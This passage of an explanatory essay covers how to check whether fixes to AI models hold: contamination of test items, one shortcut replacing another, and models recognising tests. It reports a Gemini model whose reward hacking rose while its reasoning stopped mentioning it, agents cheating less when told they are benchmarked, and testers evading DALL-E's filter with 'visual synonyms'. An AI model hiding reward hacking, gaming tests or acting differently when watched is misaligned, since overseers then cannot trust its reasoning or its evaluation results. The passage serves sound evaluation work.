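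Finally, new testers who haven't seen the first findings should try to break the repaired model. People who know the old prompts will tend to write variations on them. Testers of an earlier version of DALL-E got past its defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. Rewording the forbidden terms might never have produced these.

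### When a model learns the test

A model can pass a repeated test because its training included the test items or close copies of them. OpenAI's automated red-teaming method produces attacks that developers can use for both training and evaluation. That is reasonable if they keep the two sets apart, but a random split isn't enough. If a program writes 50 variants of each seed prompt, and the developer trains on 40 and tests on 10, each test item has 40 near-copies in the training data. Dividing the seeds before generating variants is safer, and dividing them by tester is safer still, since one person's prompts often share a trick.

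Separating the items isn't enough if they all resemble the testers' attacks. Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial questions can help with other adversarial questions but work less well elsewhere than training on ordinary data, so a retest needs ordinary questions too.

Publishing a test also makes its items more likely to end up in later training data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for new models, keeps its benchmark items private for this reason, but outsiders then can't check the items for mistakes. A developer could publish some items with an account of how people wrote them, and keep the rest for testing.

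### When one shortcut replaces another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model can use more than one shortcut. They made the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding an object beside each car. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of cars have a matching background, such as an alley for a city car, and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant.

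Li and colleagues then trained networks with and without labels for these cues. The table shows accuracy on images like those in training, followed by the change in percentage points when one or both cues are misleading. Group DRO trains for the group with the highest loss.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
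| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

When the repair used only background labels, the accuracy lost to a misleading background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the accuracy lost to a misleading object grew from 11.3 points to 26.9. The repair would have looked successful in a retest that varied only the background. It would also have looked successful in a test on the hardest images, where both cues mislead, because accuracy there rose from 29.3% to 39.5%. Using labels for both cues reduced both losses, but ordinary accuracy fell by about 6 points.

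Methods that infer the cues have the same problem. *Just Train Twice* gives extra weight to the examples a first model gets wrong, which depend on the shortcut that model is using at the time. After one pass through the data, the first model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of test images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Using the mistakes from the first pass reduced the loss from a misleading background to 8.1 points and increased the loss from a misleading object to 13.3. Using those from the second pass increased the background loss to 23.3 points and reduced the object loss to 5.3.

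The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. In ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons have a watermark, and adding one to test pictures of cartons raised a network's accuracy on them by 30 points. After training designed to reduce reliance on texture, the increase was 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures. Many of the other ImageNet differences that Li and colleagues count as evidence of a stronger shortcut are also small.

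Alavi tested the conclusion with a simple mathematical model and then with neural networks. In the mathematical model, each cue adds to a score if it points to the right answer and subtracts if it misleads. The answer is right if the total is above zero. Suppose the car itself counts for 2, the background for 3 and the object for 2.5.

| Misleading cue | Total before the repair | Total once the background no longer counts |
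|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| Object | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

Removing the background makes the model wrong whenever the object misleads, because the background no longer outweighs the object. The object's own weight hasn't changed. A repair can therefore expose a second shortcut without strengthening it, which affects how to read "Amplifies" in Li and colleagues' title, which ends "Where Mitigating One Amplifies Others". The lowest total still rises from −3.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model.

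Neural networks mostly behaved this way. Alavi trained them on bird photographs with two misleading cues, a background and a watermark. Removing the background's influence raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the influence of both cues raised accuracy in the worst group to 98.2%. One prediction failed in a separate experiment with four artificial cues. Further repairs should not have affected images whose misleading cues had all been dealt with, but accuracy on those images fell by 8.5 points. The networks in that experiment were only moderately good at the task, and the remaining shortcuts had been preventing some of their mistakes.

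Alavi's results also show a weakness in flip rates. When eight shortcuts all pointed to the same answer, changing one rarely changed the prediction because the other seven still supported it. In three of five runs, a test based on flips found none of the shortcuts. A test that measured changes in the model's underlying scores found all eight. Developers should use these scores in retests and try misleading combinations of cues as well as single ones.

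None of this helps with a cue that nobody has identified. Li and colleagues' own repair, which trains a separate final layer for each type of cue, reduced all three losses on UrbanCars to below 6 points, but someone has to name the types first. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a good score on known shortcuts doesn't show that a model is using the right features. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes another method for handling several shortcuts at once, says the effects of interactions between shortcuts are unknown. Alavi's additive rule is a partial answer, but it was tested mainly on images with cues that researchers had added.

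### When training removes only the visible sign

A repair can also teach a model to stop mentioning a behaviour while continuing it. Google found this in a model that was reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning.

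According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows why the drop in mentions of hacking was misleading. Suppose the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260. The model would have mentioned 888 at the start and 801 at the end, a drop of only about 10%, while the unmentioned hacks rose from 112 to 459. Anyone who judged the training by how often the model mentioned hacking would have seen a large improvement, even though hacking had increased.

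In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though the run was small and not part of any released model.

The same thing could happen with bias. If a developer trains a medical model not to mention a patient's income in its explanations, the model may still recommend fewer scans for poor patients. A retest should therefore use counterfactual pairs to compare the recommendations, and treat the explanations as extra evidence.

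### When a model recognises the test

Recent models often identify a conversation as a possible test, so a good result on a retest may not carry over to ordinary use. This can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles while working as agents. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

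In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a larger effect from a single sentence. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment, and in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures. Peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from one environment.

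Both studies concern agents, but models can also recognise bias tests, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the Implicit Association Test. Developers can reduce the problem by hiding test items in realistic requests and comparing the results with anonymised data from real use.

### What developers publish

The broad methods developers describe in 2026 would suit ordinary faults. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the work into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to make the model misbehave. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between evaluations and real use.

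However, these accounts focus on other problems. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has long chapters on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. It also assesses cheating, which is a failure of reliability, but safety reports like this are not designed to show whether a model still favours the first option it is given or gives worse advice in Tamil.

An overall score isn't enough to judge whether a repair holds. Gray Swan reports that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show whether Google had found any of these forms of cheating in an earlier model and tried to repair them. To judge a repair, readers need results for old and new versions on the same unseen items, along with results for cases where the old behaviour was right.

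OpenAI's account of the goblins comes closer, because it follows one ordinary fault from version to version.
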